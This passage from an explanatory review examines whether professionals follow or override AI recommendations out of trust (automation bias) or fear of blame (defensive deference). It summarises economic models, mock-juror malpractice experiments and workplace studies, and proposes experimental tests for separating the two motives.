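Other models predict that people who worry about their reputation will instead reject advice they should follow. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), a worker makes a forecast after seeing an algorithm's forecast, and a manager then judges how skilled the worker is. Half of workers are highly skilled and predict better than the algorithm, while the rest predict worse. Workers know which group they are in, but the manager doesn't.

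The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgement and less skilled workers copied the algorithm. But this arrangement cannot last, because if only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, the manager would take any override as proof of skill, even when the worker turned out to be wrong. Less skilled workers would then start overriding it too, which would make overriding it weaker evidence of skill. This would continue until less skilled workers who disagreed with the algorithm gained as much on average from copying it as from overriding it.

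Less skilled workers may almost always override an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. In Weitzner's numerical example, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and less skilled workers 55%. When less skilled workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it only about 1.5% of the time. Workers with access to the algorithm are right 58.5% of the time on average, which is worse than the algorithm alone and almost the same as without it. If everyone used it efficiently, they would be right 61% of the time.

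These overrides are defensive decisions in Artinger and colleagues' sense. Weitzner differs from McLaughlin and Spiess on how people react to a mistaken override. For McLaughlin and Spiess, a mistake is worse if it went against the advice than if it followed it. In Weitzner's example, a mistaken override is slightly better for the worker's reputation. Using the formulas and numbers in that example, a manager thinks a worker who wrongly overrode the algorithm has a 46.2% chance of being highly skilled, compared with 45.3% for one who wrongly followed it.

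Weitzner's result holds only if the manager can compare the worker's forecast with the algorithm's, and if workers know how skilled they are. A guaranteed long-term wage would remove the incentive, and so would frequent forecasts, because the manager would quickly learn each worker's ability from the results. Some workers must also be better than the algorithm. If everyone knew that the algorithm outperformed the whole profession, an override would no longer suggest expertise. This last condition is likely to fail in more jobs as AI improves, and workers in those jobs would lose this reason to override.

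A field experiment supports the prediction that people avoid relying on AI when others are watching. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on the online labour platform Upwork to categorise images. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. An HR specialist would evaluate them, and the best could return at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

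When their reliance on the AI was visible rather than private, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had been told that the specialist would judge them only on their likely accuracy on the same task with the same AI help, so they had little reason to hide their use of it. Telling them that the specialist knew about their strong work history made no difference. Their choices about what to emphasise in public feedback suggested that they feared looking unsure of their own judgement.

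The fear was realistic. Almog had returning workers rate one another and based their pay only on the accuracy of the person they ended up with. They still gave people lower ratings for using the AI. Accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one more wrong answer.

This is good evidence that people worry about appearing dependent on AI, but it is weak evidence against defensive deference. The workers had a reputation for skill to protect, but they risked little blame for mistakes. The specialist saw overall rates and never had to explain a disaster that the AI had warned about, and a wrongly categorised image wouldn't hurt anyone or lead to a lawsuit.

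### When reputation favours following

Self-protection can lead someone to follow the AI or override it, depending on how much they would gain from being right alone and lose from being wrong alone. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) model this choice with four payoffs. Being right along with the AI is worth 1, and being wrong along with it is worth −1. Being right when the AI is wrong may be worth more than 1, because the person has shown that they are better than the machine. Being wrong when the AI is right may be worth less than −1, because the person has nobody to share the blame with.

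Whether a person should override the AI depends on a ratio that Lagziel and Tsodikovich call γ. Its numerator is how much better it is to be right alone than wrong with the AI, and its denominator is how much better it is to be right with the AI than wrong alone. A person should override when they think the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + γ). If γ is 1, this threshold is 50%, as it would be for someone who cared only about being correct.

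Suppose a doctor gets no special credit for being right alone but gets a payoff of −3 for being wrong alone. Then γ is 2/4, or 0.5, and shared blame is enough to make the doctor override only if the AI is more than 67% likely to be wrong. Now suppose that being right alone is worth 3 and being wrong alone is no worse than being wrong together. Then γ is 4/2, or 2, and the doctor overrides if the AI is more than 33% likely to be wrong. The first doctor resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's judge, and the second resembles Weitzner's worker.

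A slightly better AI can make the first doctor's decisions much worse. In an example from Lagziel and Tsodikovich, the person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right about 75% of the time and γ is 0.5. If 60 of 100 patients are healthy and 40 are ill, the software will flag about 18 whom the doctor thinks are healthy, and the doctor will be right about 12 of them. So when the software flags one of these patients, the doctor knows that the flag is about twice as likely to be wrong as right.

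If the software's accuracy is just below 75%, the chance that the flag is wrong is slightly above 67%, and the doctor overrides it. The doctor then treats patients as ill only when both doctor and software judge them ill, and is correct for 81 of the 100 patients. If the software's accuracy rises just above 75%, the chance that the flag is wrong falls slightly below 67%. The doctor now follows the software every time and is correct for only 75 patients. Among the 18 disputed patients, the doctor makes 6 correct decisions instead of 12. The doctor's beliefs have hardly changed, and the doctor still thinks most of these flags are wrong.

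With γ at 2, the same thing happens in reverse. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor's accuracy rises just above 75%, the doctor starts ignoring the AI completely, and the share of correct decisions again drops from 81% to 75%.

Lagziel and Tsodikovich take the four payoffs as given. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of how some of them could arise from what an observer expects an expert to do. Sometimes an AI disagrees with a person because it detected something the person overlooked, such as a clause in a contract. An expert would accept the correction, so refusing it looks incompetent. At other times both notice the same fact but interpret it differently. For example, a hiring manager may consider a gap in someone's employment a warning sign, while the AI gives it no weight. An expert would stick to their own interpretation, so following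 the AI looks like admitting weaker judgement, and less skilled people reject good advice to avoid that.

An observer can tell these cases apart only if the AI shows its reasons. If it gives only a recommendation, even an expert may follow it, suspecting that they have overlooked something. Less skilled people can then follow it too without standing out, and under the model's assumptions, anyone who overrides it shows that they are less skilled. Following the recommendation is now better for people's reputations, and in this model it also makes the less skilled more accurate, because the AI interprets the evidence better than they do. Li and colleagues assume that people care only about their reputation and that observers attribute any departure from expert behaviour to low skill, so the pressure to follow AI is probably weaker in practice.

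The pressure to override also depends on how much the observer can see. According to Li and colleagues, letting people consult the AI in private can improve their decisions, because nobody will know they changed their minds. Revealing the correct answer afterwards can also help, because people then benefit from being accurate, but not if they care much more about reputation than accuracy. In Almog's experiment, workers still held back from using the AI even though the specialist saw how accurate they were.

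Many professionals face both pressures. A radiologist may look replaceable if they never disagree with the software, but may be sued if they dismiss a correct warning. The easiest way to satisfy both pressures would be to override the software on minor findings, where a mistake would do little harm, and defer to it on dangerous ones. The radiologist's overall override rate could then look reasonable even if they regularly gave in to the software on the findings that mattered most.

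## What evidence could tell the two apart?

An override rate shows how often a radiologist rejected the software's advice, but not how often they privately disagreed with it. The usual measures of reliance have the same gap. Raees and Papangelis define three of them:

- The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice.
- The switch fraction covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
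- The weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. It is the distance the person moved after seeing the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the AI's.

Suppose an insurance assessor values a claim at £10,000, an AI values it at £20,000, and the assessor settles on £15,000. The weight of advice is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. The assessor may now believe the claim is worth £15,000, or may still believe it is worth £10,000 and have moved halfway so that nobody could accuse them of ignoring the AI.

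In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. This design shows what people thought before the advice, but to distinguish automation bias from defensive deference, researchers need to know what people thought after it. Trust questionnaires don't show this either, because they usually measure trust in the system as a whole, and a radiologist who generally distrusts the software may still find one of its marks convincing.

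Twenty of the 22 papers studied lay people or crowd workers, who usually had little to lose by overriding the AI. Defensive deference would rarely arise in such experiments, so this research is likely to find cognitive causes even if strategic ones are common at work.

Some definitions of automation bias, like the measures, do not distinguish trust from fear. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) defines it as the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from what they would have decided alone, which could reflect either fear or trust.

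In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) compare what a person would decide with and without a recommendation, but leave open why the two decisions differ. They also allow for the person to have preferences the organisation doesn't know and private information it may never observe. Their comparison can measure how much advice changes decisions, but to find out why, a researcher has to change something that should affect one cause but not the other.

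### Six tests

| What the researcher does | Prediction if people follow wrong advice because of automation bias | Prediction if they follow it because of defensive deference |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a private estimate beside the official decision | The private estimate moves to the AI's answer | The private estimate conflicts with the official decision |
| Makes decisions anonymous | People follow wrong advice about as often | People follow it less often |
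| Protects people who override from blame | People follow wrong advice about as often | People follow it less often |
| Cuts the workload or makes checking easier | People follow wrong advice less often | People follow it about as often |
| Adds a recommendation that carries no new information | Decisions stay the same, if people realise it is redundant | Decisions move towards the recommendation |
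| Compares cautious with risky advice | People follow both about equally | People follow cautious advice more, because overriding it is more dangerous for them |

The most direct way to tell the two apart is to ask people for their private estimate. Researchers need to ask doctors both how likely the disease is and what would be best for the patient, because a doctor can doubt the AI's flag and still sincerely want a follow-up. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to answer honestly. However, asking may prompt people to form a judgement they would otherwise have skipped, which would make automation bias look rarer than it is. If people give their official decision first, they may adjust their private answer to match it, which would make defensive deference look like automation bias. If they give their private answer first, they may be more reluctant to follow the AI afterwards.

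The effect of anonymity depends on what other people can see when decisions are not anonymous. People are under pressure to follow the AI if others can see which of their overrides went wrong, but they can be under pressure to follow it less if others see how often they switched to its answer, as in Almog's experiment with freelancers. Outside the laboratory, other things usually change along with visibility. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. This fits defensive deference, but Almog points out that the judges' career incentives changed at the same time as the public's attention.

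A hospital could try to change who bears the blame by promising to pay any claim that arises from an override. But radiologists may not believe the promise, or may worry more about their colleagues' opinion than about the money. Being held less responsible also doesn't always mean being punished less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants considered people less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, but did not punish them less. A researcher should therefore check that radiologists expect a smaller penalty, not just less responsibility. Radiologists might also take the promise as a sign that the hospital thinks the software is often wrong, which would reduce their trust in it and so reduce automation bias as well.

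Cutting the workload can reduce defensive deference too. With more time, a doctor can find and properly document evidence for overriding the AI, which makes the override safer for the doctor. Strong automation bias may not decrease at all with a lighter workload, as Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists suggested.

A recommendation carries no new information about a defendant if it follows mechanically from a risk score that the judge has already seen. In McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier model, adding such a recommendation can only distort decisions. Kentucky's bail reform offers a real example, since researchers can separate the effect of its recommendations from the effect of the underlying predictions. If the recommendation changes a judge's decisions, though, the judge may have learned from it what the court system wants and followed it out of respect rather than fear. A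 loss-averse judge would also react to the recommendation, even with nobody to blame them. Another judge might not notice that the recommendation repeats the score and so count the same evidence twice, which is automation bias.

The same test can miss defensive deference. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor may read a high risk score as an implicit recommendation to order a medical test. If judges read scores the same way, they may already have been deferring to the scores out of fear, in which case adding an explicit recommendation would change little.

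The comparison between cautious and risky advice depends on how many cases are close to the decision threshold. In the earlier bail example, loss aversion lowered the threshold for detention from 0.20 to 0.11 after advice to detain and raised it to 0.33 after advice to release. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants have a risk between 0.11 and 0.20, and 10 have a risk between 0.20 and 0.33. Advice to detain could then change three times as many decisions as advice to release, even though the judge isn't afraid of how anyone will react to either mistake. A defensive motive can also fail to produce the expected pattern, for example because a judge who wants cover will readily follow advice to release.

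In all of these comparisons, the groups should see similar advice in similar proportions. In Raji and Liu's models, judges follow advice more when they see it in a larger share of their cases, and less when it flags more people as high-risk or when they see it make more errors. One trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed a judge risk scores only in even-numbered cases, and Raji and Liu suggest that a judge in this position might ignore the scores to treat everyone consistently. Their evidence comes from models and simulations, so the size of these effects on real judges is unknown. Many experiments also include far more wrong advice than people would meet at work, to produce enough errors to study. Participants who notice the errors may become more suspicious than they would be in their jobs, and the experiment would then understate automation bias.

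### Traces of attention

Computer logs and eye trackers can show how long someone spent on a case, which records they opened and where they looked. These data are good evidence of weak automation bias. If a doctor accepts a dangerous prescription after two seconds without opening the patient's allergy record, they can't have privately rejected the advice on the basis of that record.

Signs of careful checking are less useful because they fit both strong automation bias and defensive deference. If a doctor reads the allergy record for a minute and still accepts the prescription, a researcher would also need to ask whether the doctor privately thinks the prescription is safe.

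People can also spend more time without thinking any better, and may open records only because they know the system logs it. When Almog made reliance on the AI visible, workers spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

### An invented example

Imagine an experiment in which the AI gives wrong advice in 100 cases, and the researcher counts how often people give the same wrong answer. All the numbers here are made up.

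| | Anonymous decision | Decision on a named record |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5 | Not measured |
| Wrong advice | 15 | 40 |

People would have made 5 of the errors without the AI. Its advice adds 10 errors when decisions are anonymous. These look like the result of changed beliefs, since nobody can blame an anonymous person. Putting people's names on the record adds another 25, which look like the result of fear of blame. On this reading, automation bias accounts for 10 of the 35 extra errors (29%) and defensive deference for 25 (71%).

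This sum works only if changed beliefs still cause 10 errors when people's names are attached to their decisions. They may not, because being identifiable can change how hard people work. According to Raees and Papangelis, people weigh the effort of thinking against the benefit of a correct answer, and a named record makes a correct answer more valuable. If extra care reduces the errors from changed beliefs to 4, fear must account for 31 of the 40 errors the researcher counts. But people might also check less when their names are on the record, perhaps because they spend the time documenting their decisions. If errors from changed beliefs rise to 20 and the researcher still counts 40 in total, fear accounts for only 15.

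Asking people in the named condition for their private estimates would help. If they gave the wrong answer in 40 of the 100 cases but privately believed it in only 9, they must have given it in the other 31 without believing it.

The table doesn't show how often people choose the wrong answer on a named record without an AI. If the wrong answer is the cautious one, such as an unneeded scan, they might choose it more often when the record is named. Suppose they did so in 20 cases. Visibility alone would then account for 15 of the 25 errors that looked like defensive deference, leaving only 10. Those 15 errors would be self-protective but would have nothing to do with deferring to an AI.

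Some errors need both causes. In the earlier example, the judge detained a defendant only because the advice raised the judge's estimate of the risk while fear lowered the threshold for detention. That judge would release the defendant if the decision were anonymous, so the subtraction would count the error entirely as an effect of visibility.

The 25 errors may also be the net result of two opposite effects. If participants in the invented experiment, like Almog's freelancers, didn't want to look dependent on the AI, and this prevented 5 errors, then fear of overriding the AI would have caused 30.

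### People whose motives are mixed or hidden

Some people persuade themselves to believe whatever is safest for them. A radiologist who would be in trouble for dismissing an AI's mark might stare at the artery until it starts to look abnormal. In a private estimate to a researcher, the radiologist would sincerely report an aneurysm, which points to automation bias. But anonymity would have made the error less likely, and that is evidence of defensive deference. Both results are accurate, because fear produced the belief and the belief led to the scan. Under the definitions used here, this is automation bias because the radiologist has no remaining doubt, but reducing the fear of blame would probably help more than training.

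A researcher could test whether fear influences what people believe, and not only what they report, by varying when they learn that their names will be attached to their decisions. One group would learn this before seeing the case, and the other only after giving a private estimate. If the first group's private estimates were closer to the AI's wrong answer, fear would probably have influenced what they believed. Extra effort would be an unlikely explanation, because it should move people away from a wrong answer.

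Other people stop checking because they know they will follow the advice anyway. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) describes a firm that intends to replace a machine whatever a test finds. The test is useless for that decision, but the firm might still run it if the manufacturer paid a bounty for documenting a fault.

A judge who receives a recommendation to detain can be in a similar position. Suppose reading the defendant's file would move the judge's risk estimate to either 0.15 or 0.50. If the judge detains defendants whose risk is above 0.20, the file is worth reading, because the judge would release the defendant at 0.15. If fear of a bad override has lowered that threshold to 0.11, the judge will detain the defendant either way and has no reason to read the file.

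This judge would look complacent, because the logs would show an unopened file and the judge would have no private opinion that conflicted with the decision. A lighter workload might not help, since the file would still make no difference to the decision. Removing the penalty would again give the judge a reason to read the file. A bounty for documenting wrong recommendations might also get the judge to read it, but the judge could collect the money and still detain the defendant.

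People may also not know why they followed the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may rely on AI to save time or avoid risks, as well as because they trust it. Someone with all three motives may remember only the trust, which is the least embarrassing to admit. Unlike interviews, experiments that vary anonymity or blame don't depend on people knowing their own motives. But they show only average effects. In the invented experiment, even if fear caused 25 of the 40 errors, the researcher could not tell which 25.

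### Why experience may not correct mistaken trust

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) prove that someone may never learn how good a machine is, even with unlimited experience of using it. In their model, a doctor repeatedly decides whether to perform a biopsy, using both their own judgement and a machine's recommendation. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who doesn't know which. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only by performing the biopsy, so without one, their opinion of the machine stays the same.

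A doctor who trusts the AI performs a biopsy only when it recommends one, so they see its correct warnings and false alarms but never the cancers it misses. Whether their trust grows depends largely on how common cancer is among their patients.

To see why, suppose that a better machine flags 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of healthy patients, while a worse one flags 70% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the model. Each correct warning multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while each false alarm halves those odds.

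If 2% of patients have cancer, the better machine will give about 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The doctor loses trust in the machine, although it deserves that trust, and goes back to biopsying the patients they themselves suspect have cancer. These biopsies reveal the cancers the machine missed as well as those it flagged, and the healthy people it correctly cleared. This evidence is fairer, so the doctor's trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough, the doctor never settles on an opinion of a better machine and keeps going back to overruling it.

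If half of the patients have cancer, the worse machine will give about 35 correct warnings and 10 false alarms per 100 patients. The doctor's estimate of the odds that it is the better machine rises about sixfold, and the doctor does not find out about the 15 cancers it missed. When the disease is common enough, the doctor may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is better, or may discover the truth.

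The doctor's mistake is to learn nothing from patients who don't have a biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor would eventually reach the right conclusion if they saw the correct answer in every case. The doctor would also reach it if they drew the right inferences from the cases without a biopsy, using the machine's recommendations and their own judgments.

Trust that develops in this way will look like automation bias in all six tests, even if the doctor carefully studies every result they receive. Defensive deference can also cut people off from evidence. A judge who doubts a recommendation to detain but follows it will never find out what the defendant would have done if released, so the judge can't build a record of correct doubts that would make the next override feel safer. Researchers can't observe whether the recommendation was wrong either, so they can't say for certain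 whether following it was overreliance.

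## Are people really blamed more for overriding AI than for following it?

Defensive deference makes sense only if a mistake is worse for someone who overrode the AI than for someone who followed it. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen predicted the opposite for cases where an AI recommends departing from standard care, the treatment most doctors would give. Malpractice liability depends on whether a reasonable doctor could have acted the same way, and the law tends to favour doctors who gave standard care. They argued that a doctor who followed the AI's advice and harmed the patient would therefore face a greater risk of liability. If so, the safest course legally is to give standard care whatever the AI recommends.

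### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on US adults in March 2020, using a story by Price and colleagues. A hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. Each participant read one of the four versions, and in all of them the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

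When the AI recommended standard care, the doctor scored an average of 5.77 for accepting the advice and 3.87 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the doctor scored 5.09 for accepting it and only 4.55 for rejecting it and giving standard care, although by Price and colleagues' reasoning, rejecting it should have been safer.

A doctor who rejects standard advice both overrides the AI and gives a non-standard dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effects of these two choices. Among doctors who gave the standard dose, the one who had followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher than the one who had overridden it. The gap was the same among doctors who gave the non-standard dose. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Participants cared about both choices, but following the AI mattered nearly twice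 as much.

Tobia and colleagues excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who completed the study, nearly all because they failed comprehension checks. Of those who remained, 761 had read about a doctor who accepted the advice and 595 about one who rejected it, so the stories about rejection were probably harder to follow. The results held when the researchers included the excluded participants.

### The replication in the United States and Germany

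In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and extended it to Germany. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides between experts hired by each side. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often settle the case. The researchers therefore recruited German physicians to stand in for these experts, and German adults to check whether any difference between the physicians and the Americans was due to nationality or medical training.

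The study used the same two-by-two design, in which the doctor accepted or rejected advice that was either standard or non-standard. Participants imagined being a juror or medical expert in a lawsuit where everyone agreed that the treatment had caused the harm. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, after excluding people who failed attention checks or did not finish the survey. The table gives their mean ratings beside those from 2020.

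| AI's advice and doctor's response | Care given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

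(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Participants in all three new samples thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. They judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people apply both tests, as Tobia and colleagues had found, and that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI.

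However, the American penalty for rejecting standard advice fell sharply, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Among doctors who gave the same dose, the penalty for overriding the AI was 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the 2020 figure. Tobia and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected the incentive to follow AI to grow as AI became more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. The two studies recruited and screened people differently and worded the question slightly differently, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes, but it leaves the size of the penalty very uncertain.

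The German results are less clear. German adults rated a doctor who gave the non-standard dose almost the same whether the doctor followed the AI (4.80) or defied it (4.73). German physicians' ratings clearly differed between the same two cases (6.07 and 5.31, respectively). When the doctor gave the standard dose, though, the physicians' ratings differed by only 0.24 points, which could easily be chance in groups of about 60. The physicians' ratings fit the idea that people apply both tests about as well as they fit the simpler idea that only whether the doctor followed the AI matters.

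The finding that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice are "equivalent" does not rule out a small penalty for rejecting it. The researchers had decided in advance to count any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the US adults, that is about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice. Their estimates were more precise than this margin, and for US adults the likely range ran from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 points in favour of accepting.

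Defensive deference is most worrying when the AI recommends what most doctors would do anyway. In those cases, a doctor who privately thinks the standard treatment is wrong for a particular patient has two reasons to give it: the AI recommends it, and it is customary. Some of what looks like fear of overriding the AI will therefore be fear of departing from custom, which doctors had before they used AI. Also, none of the average ratings in 2023 was below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average thought that a reasonable doctor could have rejected even standard advice.

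### Missed findings on scans

Every doctor in both chemotherapy experiments had an AI, so the ratings cannot show whether overriding it made a doctor look worse than having no AI, or whether following it made a doctor look better. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included a no-AI comparison in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 652 people to judge a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants in each group who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

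| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and only 1% of the scans it clears contain an abnormality | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to blame a radiologist who missed a bleed the AI had caught than one who missed it without AI. They were about 6 points less likely to blame a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, but that difference could be chance. In the cancer case, blame was about 13 points more likely when the AI had caught the cancer and about 2 points less likely when it had missed it too. The penalty for overriding the AI therefore looks larger than the protection from agreeing with it.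 But with roughly 130 people in each group, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest amount of protection.

Agreeing with the AI protected the radiologist much more when participants knew that the AI rarely misses anything. Only 34% then blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed, 22 points fewer than with no AI. If a system that reliable also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. Learning that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the penalty for dismissing a correct alarm about a bleed, and reduced the penalty in the cancer case from about 13 points to about 8. How much blame a radiologist faces therefore depends partly on what a lawyer tells the jury about the software, so disclosing error rates is a possible remedy.

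In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and expect it to get everything right. The results on error rates support this. But some of the penalty may have little to do with AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI alert points out the abnormality before the radiologist makes the error. A note from a human colleague would do the same, but the experiment had no group in which a colleague had spotted the bleed. It therefore shows that people blame a radiologist more for dismissing a correct warning, but not that they do so more when the warning comes from AI than when it comes from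 a colleague.

The experiment also didn't ask mock jurors about a radiologist who harmed a patient by accepting a false alarm. When the software flags a bleed, the radiologist can dismiss the flag and risk missing a real bleed, or accept it and risk treating a patient for a bleed that isn't there. The second mistake can also be serious, because a stroke patient may need a clot-dissolving drug that doctors will withhold if they believe the brain is bleeding. The chemotherapy experiments did compare harmful acceptance with harmful rejection of the same advice, so they test the premise more directly, even though they lack a group without AI.

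### How much the penalty could change a decision

The threshold model described earlier gives a rough estimate of this penalty's effect. Suppose a radiologist cares four times as much about missing a bleed as about raising a false alarm, and so reports a bleed whenever its probability is above 20%. Now suppose their concern about a miss grows in proportion to the share of mock jurors who blame them. As that share rises from 56.3% to 72.9%, the threshold falls to about 16%. The radiologist's decision would change only when the probability is between 16% and 20%, so they would still dismiss most of the flags they firmly disbelieved.

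But a jury can magnify a difference in individual opinions. If twelve people with these opinions voted independently, a majority would side with the patient about 56% of the time with no AI and about 92% of the time when the AI had caught the bleed. Using those figures, the threshold falls to about 13%. This is only an illustration, because real jurors talk to each other and many courts require more than a bare majority. The fear of being sued at all could move the threshold further.

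### One reading or two

The penalty also depends on how the radiologist reached the decision. In a second experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, 2026), 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

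One group judged a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other group judged a radiologist who had read it once without the AI and then again with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (nearly 75%) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different sets of people, but the similarity suggests that reading the scan twice may remove most of the penalty, which is why the researchers propose it as a remedy.

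Participants probably saw the second reading as a sign of care, or gave the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment changed both together, so it can't show which mattered. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may have come across as passive deference to the machine. That can't be right, because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

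### Managers and bonuses

A manager may punish a worker for overriding AI long before any court considers the decision. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment on this by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Participants playing workers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, playing managers, then decided the workers' bonuses. According to the press release on ResponseSource, some managers saw all of the recommendations, some saw one and some saw none.

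Managers paid lower bonuses to workers who departed from the AI's advice, even when the workers' own decisions were better and turned out better. This incentive is harsher than in Bernstein's experiments, where radiologists got into trouble only when they were wrong. In the threshold model, a penalty for every override has the same effect as paperwork, and if it is large enough, people will follow advice they know to be wrong. The researchers conclude that workers over-relied on the AI because they feared punishment, and that this made decisions worse.

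If these results hold up, they are the most direct evidence that overriding AI is risky in ordinary jobs. But the press release gives no sample size or bonus amounts, so we can't judge whether the penalty was large or whether it appeared in every version of the experiment. It is also unclear how much the managers knew. If the AI is usually better than the worker, a manager may reasonably attribute one successful override to luck.

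The results also conflict with Almog's experiment with freelancers, in which raters rated people lower for accepting the AI's recommendations. One possible reason is that Almog's raters knew how often each person had abandoned their own first answer, which can look like a lack of confidence. Managers who see only a recommendation and a final decision cannot tell whether a worker who followed the AI had at first disagreed with it.

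### Lower pay and more regret for people who use AI

People also penalize workers for using AI. Across 11 studies with 3,846 participants, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) found that people consistently paid these workers less. In the first study, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average, but only $33 if the designer had asked to use an AI system. In a later study, participants offered slightly more when the designer asked to work with another designer than when the designer worked alone, so the penalty was not simply for needing help.

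Two of the studies involved real money. In one, 140 people divided a $1 bonus among four workers who had each written a social media post. The researchers had randomly labelled two of the four as AI users. Those two received 35 cents between them, and the other two received 65. In the other study, people could give a single worker up to $5. They gave an average of $2.28 if they thought the worker had used AI and $3.27 if they had no information about AI use. Participants apparently felt that AI users deserved less credit, and this feeling affected bonuses less when an employment contract set the amount.

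This is strong evidence that using AI can cost people money, but it bears only indirectly on whether they should override it. None of the workers had made a serious mistake, and participants did not know whether the workers had followed the AI's suggestions or rejected most of them. A worker may well get less credit for a good result because they used AI, and still be blamed more for a bad one if they ignored its warning.

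Failures can also feel worse after relying on AI. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a newly hired consultant who got help with a market report from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In the scenario, the client then complained that the report was poor. Participants told they had used AI while their colleagues usually asked an analyst reported an average regret of 4.33 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.82 when their colleagues usually used AI too, and about 3.1 for participants who had asked the analyst, whatever their colleagues usually did.

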